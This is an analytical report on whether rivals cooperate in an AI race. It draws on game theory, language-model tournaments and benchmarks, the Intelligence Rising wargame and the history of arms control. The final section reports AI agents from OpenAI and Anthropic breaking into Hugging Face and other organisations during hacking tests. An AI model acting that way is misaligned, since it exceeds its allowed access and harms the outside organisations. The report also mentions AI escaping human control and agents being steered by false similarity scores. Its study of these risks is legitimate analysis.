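The programs in Axelrod's tournaments always made the move their rules specified, and their opponents always received an accurate record of it. Governments and companies have neither guarantee, since a laboratory might exceed a limit by accident or an inspector might misread the evidence. Game theorists call such errors noise, and tit for tat performs badly when they occur. In this example, both players use tit for tat and player A makes one mistake in the second round.

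| Round | A | B | Points for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| **2** | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| **3** | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| **4** | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| **5** | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

Each player is now punishing the other for its last punishment, and both average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If B also defects by mistake in round 6, when A is due to defect, both will keep defecting, earning 1 point a round, until one of them makes another mistake. Over a very long match with occasional errors, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points a round, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. Something similar happened in the first tournament when tit for tat met JOSS, a program that copied it but occasionally defected. Tit for tat scored 225 in that match, barely above the 200 points for constant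 mutual defection.

One remedy is a generous version of tit for tat, which ignores some defections at random. In the example, exactly one player is due to retaliate in each round, so if both players forgive 10% of the time, there are nine retaliations on average before one of them forgives. If they forgive a third of the time, there are two. If they forgive more often than that, an opponent can gain by defecting occasionally, because defecting once against a cooperator gains it 2 points and being punished in the next round loses it 3.

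The other remedy is contrition, in which a player that has defected by mistake accepts its punishment. In the example, A would cooperate in round 4 instead of answering B's defection. B would also cooperate, because A had cooperated in round 3, so the quarrel would end after one retaliation. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod found in 1995 that both generosity and contrition could restore cooperation after a mistake.

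Contrition works only if the player at fault knows it is at fault. If an inspector wrongly reports that A has cheated, B punishes A, but A believes it did nothing wrong and has no reason to accept the punishment. Generosity still helps, because it works regardless of whose mistake started the retaliation. The staged response that Baker and colleagues recommend to inspectors is a more sensible form of generosity than ignoring violations at random.

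People seem to discover some of this for themselves. In an experiment that Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber published in 2012, random errors sometimes changed the moves players had chosen. When the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, the successful strategies did not retaliate after a first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing a rival.

### A disaster threshold that nobody can locate

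Nobody in an AI race knows how far development can go before it causes a disaster, whereas a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can see how much it has lost from each defection. As Mengesha noted, cooperation collapses in climate experiments when players do not know where the threshold for catastrophe lies. In a 2012 experiment of this kind, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did little harm to cooperation.

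An invented example shows why it matters whether players know where the threshold is. Ten players must contribute 150 units between them, or each will lose 50. If the others have given 135, the last player can avoid losing 50 by giving 15, so it should give. It is therefore stable for everyone to give 15, but it is also stable for everyone to give nothing, as in a trust dilemma. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Within that range, each extra unit reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 0.5 to each player. The ten players together gain 5, but the player who gives the unit gives up 1 to gain 0.5. No player wants to give, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

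In AI development, the contribution would be restraint, and the threshold would be the point at which developers lose control. Firms might agree that a limit is necessary but each still push a little further, because each step seems to add very little risk.

A larger catastrophe could reverse this. If each player stood to lose 200 instead of 50, each extra unit contributed would be worth 2 to the player who gave it, and everyone would have reason to contribute even without knowing the threshold. Human extinction is a far larger loss than any experimenter can impose on volunteers, so governments that take the danger seriously may cooperate more than the players did. The experiment is a better guide to governments that think the loss would be moderate or would fall on others.

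### Language models in repeated games

AI models have become popular subjects for these experiments because they can play thousands of games cheaply and explain their moves. Their behaviour also matters in its own right if governments and companies use them to advise on decisions or negotiate.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments that pitted language models against ten classic programs, including tit for tat. Most tournaments began with two copies of each player, 24 in all, and lasted five phases. After each phase, successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros used Axelrod's payoffs, told the models to maximise their total score, and varied the chance that each round would be the last. The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

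| Chance that each round is the last | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 85% | 88% |
| **25%** | 77% | 87% |
| **75%** | 2% | 96% |

When most matches ended almost immediately, Gemini stopped cooperating. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out by the third phase. At the end, 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini and the other eight played suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round.

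Gemini's behaviour matches the theory. Against an opponent who cooperates until the player first defects and then always defects, the better strategy depends on how likely each round is to be the last. If that chance is 10%, cooperating throughout earns an average of 30 points and defecting throughout earns 14. At 25%, the averages are 12 and 8. At 75%, they are 4 and 5.3, so defecting scores higher, because the match will probably end before the opponent can respond. An AI race in which one secret breakthrough could be decisive may resemble the 75% case, even if the states have a long history of dealing with each other.

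No strategy did best in every tournament. In the tournament with the more advanced models and a 10% chance that play would end, the most successful player was a program that guessed its opponent's strategy and chose the best reply. It grew from two copies to seven. With older models and the same chance of ending, the most successful player was a simple rule that repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. When the chance was 25%, the mix of players hardly changed, and the advanced models' tournament ended with the same mix it started with.

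Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may explain some of these results. The models were also small, and developers have since replaced them. But a model that always cooperates is at risk whichever company made it.

### Stories and payoffs

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 scenarios about dangers such as military escalation and election manipulation. Each scenario has the structure of a simple game but is written in prose, which is closer to what real decision-makers face than a table of payoffs. Each model played against a copy of itself. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

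The models chose the action that was best for both sides in 61% of cases overall and in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas. They did only somewhat better in trust dilemmas, at 57%, even though mutual cooperation is stable in those games. Advocates of cooperation often argue that an AI race is a trust dilemma. If governments behaved like these models, convincing them of this would make them only somewhat more likely to cooperate.

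Cooperation varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Five of the 15 models cooperated more often in prisoner's dilemmas than in trust dilemmas, the opposite of what the games' payoffs would suggest. They may have been responding to the stories more than to the incentives. When Cobben and colleagues showed the models only the payoffs, without a story, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made the models almost 11 percentage points less likely to choose the best joint outcome in prisoner's dilemmas and Chicken.

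In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. The models did well, choosing the best joint action 77% of the time, apparently because the risk of a crash deterred them. This fits the one-shot models in which a state holds back unilaterally if the potential catastrophe is bad enough.

An AI model both wrote these scenarios and decided which were realistic enough to keep. Two people who classified a sample of 30 agreed on the type of game in 26 of them, so the scenarios are at least recognisable. The results are still evidence about AI models, not about ministers. When a government asks an AI for strategic advice, a change of wording can alter the answer.

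### Adding institutions

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which rules or institutions would lead self-interested AI models to cooperate. They had six models play four games in which individual and collective interests conflict, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each to maximise its own points. They then added the rules or institutions one at a time.

With repetition, a model met the same opponent for several rounds, each with an 80% chance of leading to another. With reputation, it met a new opponent every round and saw a record of that opponent's past moves. With mediation, players could delegate their decision to a mediator, which followed a published plan that depended on who else had delegated. With contracts, players paid each other according to how they acted. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

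The scores in the table run from 0, the result if everyone defects, to 1, the result if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after a simulation in which the more successful models gradually replaced the less successful ones.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Reputation, including partners' past partners** | 0.227 | Not measured |
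| **Reputation, own record only** | 0.321 | Not measured |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can make cooperation stable, but universal defection can also remain stable under them. They differed mainly in how well the models used them. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators were easier to understand, whereas a reputation system required the models to interpret someone else's history. Giving the models more history made matters worse.

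Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removed the models that played badly, and cooperation became almost universal. Competition between AI companies therefore need not penalise cautious behaviour if the rules reward it. But countries that play badly cannot be replaced, so the average score before selection is probably the better guide to relations between states.

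Even that average can hide an unequal outcome, because a contract can help both parties and still leave one much better off. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash answering without reasoning first scored 1.138, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557 because its payments were sometimes too generous.

Contracts and mediation also depended on enforcement by the experimenters. Required payments always arrived, and mediators always followed their plans. No authority can guarantee this between the United States and China. Repetition needs no such authority, so its score of 0.587 may be nearer to what rivals can achieve on their own. Changing the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma, but every value in that range is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that cooperation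 collapsed when the chance of another round was 25%.

Cobben and colleagues also tested mechanisms, but only by describing them in the prompt. Telling six models that a trusted mediator had recommended an action raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points, the largest improvement. Contracts, which had ranked first in the other study, added only 3 points. In Chicken, contracts raised the share of games ending in a crash from 6% to 38%, because each model was playing a copy of itself and often went straight when it was told that the other driver had agreed to swerve. Non-binding messages raised the share to 26%.

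Design partly explains the difference. A contract that changes the payoffs gives both players a reason to keep it, but a player that only hears the other's promise may take advantage of it. A less cautious company could likewise take advantage of a rival's public commitment to pause. That would be a reason to make the commitment conditional or attach a penalty, although a pledge made without a rival in mind may still be worth making for its own sake.

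Tewolde warns that these experiments compare particular designs and do not settle which kind of mechanism is best. Reputation might work better if the agents could first agree on what counts as good behaviour. He describes newer work in which models cooperated more when they were told that their opponent was similar to them. An arbitrary similarity score had much the same effect, so a hostile agent could presumably get them to cooperate by giving a false one. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, for example if two AI companies colluded to take risks at everyone else's expense.

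### Intelligence Rising

Unlike these games, role-playing exercises include domestic politics, espionage and the chance to propose something the designers never thought of. The most thoroughly documented one about AI is Intelligence Rising. Four of its organisers describe it in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

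Four teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. In every turn, each team divides its research effort between projects and takes two political actions it devises, openly or in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The teams work towards radically transformative AI, which the organisers associate with artificial general intelligence, and another dice roll determines whether the result is safe.

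Most games had between 8 and 12 players, including students and employees of AI companies, insurers and think tanks. At least 39 games had some players with expert knowledge of the field. Most of the games took place in Britain or the United States, and none in China.

Races developed in most games, sometimes between companies and sometimes between states acting through companies. Teams stole AI models or research secrets in almost every game, often late enough to undo the victim's lead. In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Katzke and Futerman predict this kind of attack on theoretical grounds. The facilitators became more worried about it after years of watching players choose it.

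Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly and that defections were common, but they do not count how many agreements the teams reached or how many survived. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Deals negotiated in a hurry near the end tended to collapse into cyberattacks or war. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on strong verification.

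Players who paused before reaching the most advanced AI often avoided a catastrophe, but pausing at the last moment was much harder. In almost every game, the facilitator gave the team about to deploy its AI the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many of the players knew about the risks and had spent the game warning others. This result counts against any plan in which the leader races ahead and then stops to make its AI safe.

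The facilitators also came to think that a deal has to protect the losing side. If neither country trusts the other to leave it alone after winning, the one that is behind may see war as its only way to survive. They concluded that governments should guarantee each other's autonomy before anyone builds the AI, but found no reliable way to stop the winner from breaking that promise.

### How the rules shape the story

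The organisers designed Intelligence Rising partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks, so its many near-disasters are not surprising. The three facilitators helped invent the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on client reports and memory for the rest. They acknowledge all of this, and add that they swapped experiences between games, so their impressions are not independent.

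Some of the findings follow almost directly from the game's rules. When several teams deploy the AI, each rolls separately for safety, and one failure is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a bad ending would be 20% with one team and 49% with three. The rules therefore make a race more dangerous when more teams deploy. This may well be true of the real world too, but 43 repetitions of the game add no evidence for it.

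The rules for agreements are similar. After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator can secretly ask each one whether it will comply or try to defect. The more effort the teams have put into verification, the harder the facilitator makes it to cheat. Players therefore cannot discover that verification is useless, because the rules assume it works. The question may also give the idea of cheating to a player who had not considered it.

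The refusal to delay deployment is better evidence, because the players were free to choose otherwise. But they were in the last turn of a game, when a player who waits may run out of time and one who risks deploying an unsafe system loses nothing once the session ends. A real president would have more reason to wait, but would also face pressures that a short exercise cannot reproduce, such as an election or advisers who are certain that the rival is about to strike.

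The choice of players also affects the results. Players who acted as the Chinese government usually took AI safety seriously and behaved more predictably than the American team. Since most players came from Europe or North America, this is better evidence of how they imagine China than of what the Chinese government would do. The facilitators found that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one.

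Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to build their own games so that researchers can compare the results. RAND's Day After AGI exercises and the AI Futures Project's tabletop games make such a comparison possible. If players refused to delay deployment under several sets of rules, it would be much harder to attribute the finding to one team's design choices. Agreement between the exercises would be weaker evidence if their designers shared a view of how an AI race works.

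### When a mistake cannot be undone

The experiments differ most from the real problem in what a player can lose. A tit-for-tat player exploited once loses 3 points in a match worth 600 and can retaliate in the next round. If a rival secretly gains a decisive strategic advantage, the other side may have no chance to retaliate. Starting with cooperation is still sensible if the first steps are small, but the advice to overlook a first defection applies less easily to advanced AI.

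Suppose a state receives a warning that its rival is breaking out of an agreement. On an invented scale, ignoring a real breakout would do the state 100 units of harm, and responding to a false alarm would do 20 by needlessly restarting the race. If responding promptly to a real breakout does little harm, the state should respond whenever the warning is more than 17% likely to be true. If the state could recover from a breakout, so that ignoring one would do only 20 units of harm, it should wait until the warning was more likely true than false. But if restarting the race were as dangerous as a successful breakout, both mistakes would do 100 units of harm and the threshold would again be 50%. How forgiving a state should be therefore depends on how dangerous it thinks a race is, as well as how much it distrusts its rival.

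States can make their situation more like a repeated game by dividing a large commitment into smaller ones. If a rival needs a 12-month lead to win and inspectors reliably check its progress every month, it can gain about a month before other states find out. Those states can then respond in proportion and resume cooperation if the rival complies. If inspectors come once a year, the first violation they find may already have decided the race. Frequent inspections would not help against a sudden advance that gives one state a decisive lead within weeks. That situation would be closer to Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest games, where the model that kept cooperating did not survive.

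## The record of earlier dangerous technologies

Unlike players in a game, the governments that built the atomic bomb or tried to ban it were making decisions that could kill people. Each case below rested on an assumption that proved false. The cases differ in how long it took anyone to notice and in what could still be done by then.

### A race against a rival that had fallen behind

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Britain started the first concerted bomb programme, then paused it for lack of resources and joined the American one as a junior partner (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

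Germany was well behind the Allies in developing an atomic bomb. By mid-1942 its authorities had decided against a full-scale effort to build one, and its physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The Allies learned this in late 1944, when American investigators following the armies found German research papers in Strasbourg.

The Manhattan Project had about eight months to stop or slow down between the discovery that Germany had no bomb and the first test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned of the discovery, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan. The Americans tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

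Racing to build an atomic bomb was reasonable in 1942, because nobody could rule out that Germany would build one first, which would have been a disaster. The case is more worrying for plans in which an AI leader races ahead and then pauses, because the American programme did not slow down once the German threat had disappeared.

### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Two of the US government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

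Later forecasts of the first Soviet atomic test were less accurate. In October 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 its analysts thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, and they repeated this estimate five days before the test (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). One American war plan assumed that the US monopoly on atomic weapons would probably last until 1956.

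The analysts went wrong mainly by underestimating the Soviet Union's uranium supply. They relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the country had too little usable ore, but by 1946 Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed. An informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The whole United States produced three to five tons a year. The shipments implied a large uranium programme, but the analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that the programme was going badly.

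The first Soviet nuclear test did not stay secret for long. Burr explains in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that an interim network for detecting nuclear explosions had been operating routinely since the spring of 1949. On 9 September the head of the CIA gave President Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific. Many officials had opposed a detection programme because they were so sure of the American lead.

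The American nuclear monopoly was less useful than its supporters had hoped. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support international control after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviets. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later. They may have deterred an invasion of Western Europe, but the CIA thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack in any case.

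After 1949 the United States sought a new lead with the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months later, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Zaidi and Dafoe date the Soviet hydrogen bomb to November 1955, when the Soviets tested a design closer to the American one, but even by that date the second lead was shorter than the first.

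### Why nobody attacked

Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for at least threatening an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the government never attacked. The public was tired of war. Military planners had few bombs and too little intelligence about Soviet atomic sites to know where to drop them. They expected an attack to start a general war in which Soviet forces would occupy much of Europe for at least a year and millions of people would die. Officials also believed it would be years before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

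This last reason is evidence that more information does not always make rivals safer. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible news of Soviet progress could have triggered a war. Public support for a preventive attack grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union could already build bombs.

The case is also only mildly reassuring about the preventive attacks that Katzke and Futerman fear. The United States held back partly because it could not find its targets and lacked the army to win the war that would have followed. Large data centres are easier to find, and a state can launch a cyberattack without an army.

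### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. In March 1946, consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted a plan known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections alone would be too weak, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous facility. It would spread its plants among many countries so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. *AI 2040* places each country's data centres within reach of the other's army for a similar reason.

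Under the scheme, the authority would supply national power plants with "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. Experts at the time mistakenly believed that such fuel was possible.

Truman gave the job of presenting the plan to Bernard Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch changed it in ways that reduced the risk to the United States. Under his version, the Soviet Union had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union replied with a plan to destroy all atomic bombs within three months and leave each country to punish its own offenders. In the final vote in December 1946, ten countries supported Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

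American supporters of the plan had assumed that some sequence of steps would be safe for both sides. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that one existed and think better diplomacy would probably not have helped. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs. They suggest that a deal might have worked in very different circumstances, such as rough equality of military power, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. That counts against Aschenbrenner's proposal to negotiate once one side has clearly won. However, they also include a circumstance in which the United States was strong enough to stop the Soviet programme by force.

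The Baruch Plan's failure did limited damage to the two states involved, because everyone could see it within months and neither had slowed its own bomb programme in the meantime. It ended the chance of stopping the arms race before it started, but weaker measures remained possible. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a forum post, points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, and the partial limits on the spread of nuclear weapons that followed.

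### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but set up no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it hidden within a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other agents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director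 of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia let American and British visitors into some civilian sites but never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits soon stopped. The discovery came about 15 years late and led to only a partial remedy.

The Soviet Union never used these weapons in a war with the West, and they did not give it control over anyone. The United States survived the long deception because it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, but a state deceived about superintelligence might not survive.

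### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The missiles were small and moved on trucks, so satellites could not reliably track them. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms.

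*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how negotiators limited what inspections would reveal. The United States proposed access to a single missile factory and devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both governments knew that such limited inspections might miss some cheating, but decided that they would catch enough.

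By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. According to American intelligence, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile later that decade and disguised the tests by firing it from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed, and separately over shorter distances from a mobile one. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and made accusations of its own. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

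The parties had assumed that the treaty could last after its inspections ended. It is uncertain whether inspectors would have found the new missile, since they had visited only declared sites. But the breach did not leave the United States defenceless, because the country had years to respond before it withdrew and already had missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft, which the treaty permitted.

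### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, also signed in 1987, phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs used in refrigerators and aerosols. Every country eventually joined. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with outsiders, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for alternatives. Governments tightened the limits as the science improved.

Monitoring under the Montreal Protocol relied on countries' reports of their own production. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. They had noticed that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. The cheating had gone unnoticed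 for about five years, but the damage was limited and the agreement survived.

The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful treaty on a dangerous technology, but it addressed an easier problem than AI. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, and no country could dominate the others by secretly making refrigerants.

### Which failures did the most harm

| | Assumption that failed | Time before anyone noticed | How they found out |
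|---|---|---|---|
| **Manhattan Project** | Germany was close behind | About two years | Captured papers |
| **American monopoly** | The Soviet Union lacked uranium | About three years | Radioactivity in the air |
| **Baruch Plan** | Both sides could accept the same steps | Months | Open negotiations |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Members would keep an unchecked promise | About 15 years | A defector |
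| **INF Treaty** | Limits would hold after inspections ended | Several years | Intelligence agencies |
| **Montreal Protocol** | Countries would report all production | About five years | Chemicals in the air |

The longest deception took place under the agreement with the weakest monitoring. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that authoritarian states hostile to the West typically violate limits that become inconvenient. The Soviet biological programme and the later Russian missile fit that description. But the Soviet Union also destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty, with inspectors watching.

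Democracies abandon inconvenient limits too, though often openly. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* lists President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had restricted missile defences since 1972, among the causes of arms control's decline. An open withdrawal gives the other side time to respond, but it can still destroy the agreement.

The two unilateral strategies failed more openly, but their consequences were harder to undo. The world's stock of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. Mistaken beliefs about Germany and Soviet uranium were only part of the reason, and nobody knows how much smaller the arsenals would have been without those beliefs.

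### How rare arms control is

These cases make agreements to limit weapons look more common than they are. Coe and Vaynman call arms control exceedingly rare. The three arms competitions they study, involving Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War superpowers, account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures how much the competitions cost, not what share of negotiations failed.

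Agreements were most likely where spying was enough to check them. Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, and slowed that competition for over a decade. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and reservists could quickly become soldiers. The wider arms race continued despite the money saved on battleships. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree to freeze their missile forces, but they reached a similar deal in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count.

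Where spying was not enough to verify compliance, inspections could reveal more than a government was willing to show. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what they saw to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that refuses inspection of its data centres might likewise be complying with an agreement on AI, and its rivals might attack it anyway.

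Even a government that signs an arms control agreement may not want restraint. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that policymakers have used such agreements to seek advantage as well as stability and disarmament, and that President Nixon pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. Weisiger referred to the collapse of the Cold War arms control regime in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (January 2024).

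Rivals have found it easier to cooperate on narrow technical problems. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada, to test whether each side could verify the size of the other's explosions. Two years later both countries ratified a treaty, signed in 1974, that limited the size of these tests. The cooperation helped the superpowers verify a limit they had already negotiated, but it did not stop either from building weapons, and it came when relations were improving for other reasons.

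### Is AI like the bomb?

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that nuclear weapons are a poor analogy for AI in several respects. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies lead AI development and may continue regardless of what governments do. However, treaties can subject private companies to inspection. Soviet inspectors were stationed for years outside a privately owned missile plant in Utah under the INF Treaty, and inspectors visit commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI companies may resist harder because, unlike those companies, they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop the product in question.

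Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also harder to count than planes and missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A treaty could count chips instead, as the 1972 agreement counted missile launchers because satellites could see them. But that agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides went on to fit several to each missile. An AI treaty that counted only chips would likewise leave developers free to compete on algorithms.

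Because AI has civilian uses, the failed interwar talks on aircraft look like a closer parallel than efforts to control nuclear weapons. A superintelligence project would resemble an aircraft factory if it looked like work on the next commercial model. Katzke and Futerman expect it to stand out from ordinary AI, which would make it more like a battleship, and they note that verification has worked in such cases before. The Montreal Protocol shows that states can give up a widely used product if they have a good substitute, and AI systems with limited capabilities might serve as one.

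The hardest objection to answer is that AI might itself escape human control. Rendall and colleagues call this a new danger, unlike the familiar ones of a rival winning an arms race or the race causing a war. Supporters of cooperation can reply that this danger makes agreement easier, since each state has reason to fear its own project as well as its rival's. The Sverdlovsk leak is a reason not to rely on this fear. Soviet leaders knew that their weapons plant had killed Soviet citizens, yet the programme continued for more than a decade. An accident that threatened the leaders themselves might have had more effect.

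Some differences make cooperation on AI look even harder. Extra nuclear weapons add little beyond a certain point, but nobody has identified such a point for AI. Hiroshima also showed everyone what atomic bombs could do, whereas the worst dangers of AI remain theoretical. However, Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

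### The cases nobody can study

If either strategy had ended in human extinction, nobody would be here to record it. Any historians would find that people survived the nuclear arms race, whether it had a 1% or a 50% chance of killing everyone. Philosophers disagree about whether survival is still some evidence that the risk was low. Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis are more informative, because people can live through them whether the risk was low or high.

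The record of agreements has the same problem, since no historians would survive to describe a treaty whose secret violation led to extinction. Smaller failures can also be missing from it. If Pasechnik had not defected, the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a success for several more years. States also tend to sign the agreements that are easiest to check, so a good record of compliance would not show that they would keep ones that are harder to check.

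These cases are too few to establish a success rate. If three of six strategies had succeeded, and the six were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The six are also far from a random sample, because three concern the same weapon within a single decade and the Soviet Union or its successor was a party to almost all of them.

Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole early nuclear period as one observation, which a single large shock could have changed. They therefore advise readers to study how officials formed their beliefs and reacted to news, and to give less weight to the outcome. For example, the CIA's trust in old geological surveys is good evidence of how a government can misjudge a rival, however likely the monopoly was to last.

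## How AI developers and governments have behaved

In 2026, AI companies and governments had to make some of the choices simulated in the models and exercises. Companies paused work on their own systems, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and the American and Chinese presidents met three times between May and November. These actions are evidence of whether rivals match each other's restraint, how long a lead lasts, and whether the two countries can agree on anything. But the evidence covers less than a year, and nearly everyone involved had other reasons for what they did.

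### Pauses after accidents

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed the promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change suggests that Anthropic expected its competitors to continue development if it paused, although it also had commercial reasons to avoid a pause.

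Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some of their work. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and it paused its riskier training for several weeks. The companies announced these pauses in August, within two weeks of each other.

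Each company had its own accident to deal with, so the pauses may not have been matched restraint, even though they look like it. Pauses can also coincide by chance. If two companies each independently take one four-week pause at a random point in a 17-week period, their pauses will overlap about 52% of the time.

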